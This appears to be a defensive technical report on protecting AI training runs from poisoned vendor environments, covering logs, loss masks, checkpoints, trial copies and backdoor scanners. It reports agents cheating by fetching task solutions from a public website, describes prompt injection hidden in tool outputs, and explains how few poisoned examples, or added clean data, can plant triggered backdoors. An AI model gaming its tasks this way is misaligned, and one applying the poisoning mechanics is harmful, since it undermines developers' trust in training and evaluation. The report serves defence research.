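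Still, an offline copy gives some protection against a hostile service. The operator can no longer see the agent's questions, choose replies for a particular customer or change the service's behaviour halfway through training. The developer can search the stored replies for repeated praise of a brand, and can repeat a training run under the same conditions. But a copy of a poisoned page is still poisoned, so someone has to examine the content. Nobody appears to have measured how much an offline copy protects against poisoning.

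Simple recordings fail when the agent makes a query that wasn't recorded. A developer can handle new queries by running its own search engine over stored pages, but this takes extra engineering and the results become increasingly outdated. When tasks need the network, Zarov and colleagues use a filter that admits only approved addresses and types of request. Earlier, they had removed solutions from the version history of one set of tasks, but the agents in 24 of 66 sessions cheated by fetching them from a public website instead.

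### Loss masks and logs

When the agent's attempts reach the training algorithm, the developer should mask the tools' text, leaving it out of the loss. This is already common and adds almost no overhead. In Zarov and colleagues' system, the training server itself records which tokens the model wrote, so the developer doesn't have to trust an outside component to report this. But nobody appears to have tested masking against the brand bias that Zhang found.

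The developer should also record which provider contributed to each update. A useful log would contain the provider's name, the hash of the environment, the full attempt, the tool replies, the score and the update number. The log takes little space. If 64,000 attempts average 20,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, the text takes up roughly 5 gigabytes.

Zarov and colleagues already label every request so that their server can assemble all the agents' work on a task into one training sample. Adding a provider label would be a small change, and it would let a developer calculate how each provider's scores affect a given behaviour. Suppose a quarter of the attempts at a vendor's tasks use its library and have an average advantage of +0.30, while the rest average −0.10. If there is no such gap on similar tasks from other vendors, this vendor's environment is favouring the library.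 The library may simply suit those tasks better, but the developer would know which environment to inspect. This check is only a proposal, and it would miss any behaviour that no one had thought to measure.

Developers can also search the log for bad attempts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a training system for command-line agents that does this with fixed rules and language-model judges. It excludes confirmed cheating from training and can flag doubtful cases for review. Language models that look for poisoning can produce mostly false alarms, as Zhang's auditors did, so simple counts of calls and scores are a better place to start.

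### Training agents to resist hostile tools

Instead of removing hostile content, a developer can teach the agent to ignore it. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, built simulated workplaces in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, document or database record that a tool will return. The reward for an attempt is

R = R_task − R_injected

where R_task measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and R_injected measures how much of the attacker's task it carried out. An agent cannot score well by refusing to act, because the user's task would remain undone.

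Mou and colleagues trained two small Qwen models by imitation, then with GRPO on 329 such cases. The table shows how often hidden instructions succeeded on the team's own benchmark and on AgentDojo, which other researchers built. "Ordinary training" means imitation and reinforcement learning, apparently without the attacks.

| Model | ToolHazard-Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 25.1% | 14.2% |
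| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 32.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained against attacks | 22.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained against attacks | 18.1% | 18.3% |

Both models also completed more of their users' tasks after the training. Practice against attacks clearly helped on AgentDojo, but ordinary training accounts for nearly all of the larger model's improvement on ToolHazard-Bench.

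The method deals with tools designed to divert the agent from its task. It would not have stopped Zhang's service, because that service helped the agent finish its task, so the agent would have earned the full reward. The method also needs a trustworthy check of what the agent did, so a developer would have to build these exercises itself or verify them as carefully as any other environment.

### Why a percentage cap can mislead

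Experiments with language models suggest that limiting an untrusted vendor to a small share of the training data may not prevent poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

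When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In a dataset of a million examples, a 1% cap per provider would admit 10,000 examples from one provider, which is 40 times 250.

These results come from pretraining and fine-tuning, but Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning. A developer cannot treat 250 as a safe limit, because the number needed varies between attacks, and the attack by Guo and colleagues needed fewer.

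A cap on a provider's share can still limit its effect on common behaviour. If most programming tasks come from honest vendors, their scores will counteract one vendor's preference for its own library, but not a backdoor.

How a developer arranges the data may also matter. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch (the set of examples used for one update). They suspect that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate updates. If so, spreading a provider's tasks evenly over a run could help an attacker. But the effect appeared only when batches contained a lot of poison, and nobody has tested grouping those tasks into fewer batches as a defence.

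### When clean data strengthens the poison

Testing each provider's data separately can also miss poisoning, because poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when a developer combines it with clean data. Clarke and colleagues call this "homeopathic learning." In one of their experiments, adding clean data raised the misalignment rate from 7% to 16%.

The effect was much larger in another experiment. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, and every request for a list contained the same user name. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Extra training on only the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

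They explain it with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the same task without the German and so leave the trigger as the explanation. The model predicts that the trained network will show this fraction of the trait when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation:

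L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the network's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76.

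Clean data from unrelated tasks has a q near zero and should have little effect. This roughly fits the misalignment experiment, where replacing the similar clean examples with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%. A developer who buys programming tasks from several vendors may create the more dangerous kind of mixture, because each vendor's tasks resemble the others' but have their own templates and tool names, which could act as the trigger.

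Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this. A developer could easily rename tools and rewrite templates, but could not remove a feature that is part of the task, such as the program a vendor simulates. The experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, mostly with two small language models, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

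### Training a disposable copy

Since isolated checks can miss an attack, the developer can train a copy of the model in the new environment, test the copy and then delete it. The copy must not write demonstrations for other models, because its demonstrations can pass on unwanted traits.

Choosing the size of the trial is difficult because a trial smaller than the real run can't reproduce both the number of poisoned tasks and their proportion. Suppose a vendor supplies 2,000 of the 100,000 tasks in a training run, and 250 of them are poisoned. A trial at one-tenth of the scale would have the right proportion but only about 25 poisoned tasks, which might be too few to have any effect. A trial with all 2,000 of the vendor's tasks and 8,000 others would include all 250 poisoned tasks, but they would make up 2.5% of the mixture instead of 0.25%. A reasonable compromise is to run several small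 trials, each with all the vendor's tasks but a different amount of similar clean data.

A trial with 10,000 of the 100,000 tasks would take about a tenth of the computing power of the full run. Using a smaller model would also save computing power, but that model might not show the same side effects, since cheating changed the character of some models much more than others.

Trial runs of this kind for individual vendors are only a proposal. OpenAI did something similar for a different reason in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied the models' behaviour in smaller runs (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's explanation).

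Ordinary tests of the copy can reveal worse performance or a change in general behaviour, but they will probably miss a backdoor. The developer should therefore repeat the tests with the vendor's templates, tool names and typical page contents in the prompt, in case one of these is the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors when the trigger is unknown. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The results are promising, but 13 models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A backdoor that shifts a choice between libraries may also be harder to find than one that always produces the same sentence.

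### Comparing models with and without a provider

A change in the copy's behaviour might come from the new environment or from the rest of the training. To separate the two, the developer can train a second copy on the same mixture, with that provider's tasks replaced by similar ones from elsewhere, and compare the two copies. Researchers routinely do this in experiments, but doing it regularly for every provider is only a proposal, mainly because of the extra training required. Checking 20 providers one at a time would take 21 runs. Removing half of the suspected providers in each round would find the source in about five rounds, if only one provider is responsible.

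Detecting a small bias takes many test questions. If one copy picks a library 20% of the time and the other picks it 23% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 questions to each, so the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 questions to each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. Training the same mixture twice also gives slightly different models, and asking more questions doesn't remove that variation. The developer needs at least a few repeated training runs to estimate it.

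The comparison can also point to the wrong provider. In the experiment with the lists of numbers, the German answers disappeared if either the poisoned lists or the clean ones were missing. A developer who removed one provider at a time would have thought both were responsible. Conversely, if two providers contribute the same poison and either one's share is enough for a backdoor, removing just one would leave the backdoor in place, and both would seem innocent.

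### Keeping checkpoints to return to

Developers routinely save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a machine fails. If they keep these checkpoints long enough, they can also use them to undo a poisoned update. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the weights take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The extra records needed to resume training exactly can raise the total to about 1.7 terabytes. Any company that trains models of this size can afford to keep a checkpoint from before each new provider's first contribution.

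Returning to a clean checkpoint is safer than trying to train the behaviour away. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Liu and colleagues' game-playing agents also kept most of their backdoor after training against honest opponents. But returning to a checkpoint loses all the useful training done since then.

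Reverting to a checkpoint removes the poison only if the checkpoint predates it, so the log has to record when each provider first affected the weights. The checkpoint file also has to be genuine, since Minnich and colleagues, writing for Microsoft in November 2026, warned about attacks that poison checkpoints. A stored hash would reveal whether anyone had altered the file since the developer saved it.

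### A worked pipeline for one purchased environment

Suppose a developer pays $1 million for 2,000 programming tasks and plans to add them to 98,000 tasks from other sources. The vendor also supplies the tests that grade the agent's solutions and a live search service that the agent may consult. The quantities below are illustrative.

1. The developer obtains the tasks, reference solutions, simulator and grader as source code, records their hashes and runs them on machines without internet access. The search service stays outside for now. A program checks every task for harmful requests and hidden instructions, and people read a sample.

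2. The developer submits empty answers, constant answers and model-written wrong solutions to the grader. At Rajan's five cents per comparison, one check of each task costs about $100. In 300 tasks where several libraries would work, the developer also submits matched pairs of solutions. The grader rejects the rival library in 40 of them, so an engineer reads those tests and repairs or removes them. If the whole set needed as much repair as the benchmark that took 404 hours, the work would take about 1,100 hours.

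3. A copy of the agent with frozen weights attempts every task eight times, using the live search service through a filter. If it searches three times per attempt, this produces 48,000 replies to study without any training. The developer compares them with another search engine's results and finds that the service mentions one company's products far more often. It then builds its own search engine over stored pages, leaves out the pages that account for the difference, and disconnects the live service.

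4. The developer trains one disposable copy on the 2,000 tasks alone and another on those tasks plus 8,000 similar ones. For comparison, a third trains on 10,000 tasks from other sources. All three use the in-house grader and the offline search engine, with search results left out of the loss. The developer tests the copies for honesty, cheating and choice of library, both with and without the vendor's templates in the prompt. If the differences are larger than those between repeated runs, the environment stays in quarantine.

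5. If the environment passes, the developer saves a checkpoint and adds the tasks to the main run, after giving them the same templates and tool names as the rest. The log records the provider behind every attempt. Every few days, a program compares the advantages of attempts with and without each library, and engineers examine the highest-scoring attempts.

6. If a problem appears three weeks later, the log shows when the vendor's tasks first affected the weights. The developer goes back to the checkpoint from before that update, removes the tasks and trains again. It also discards any demonstrations that the affected model wrote in the meantime. If no problem appears and the vendor sends an update, the new version goes into quarantine and starts again at the first step.
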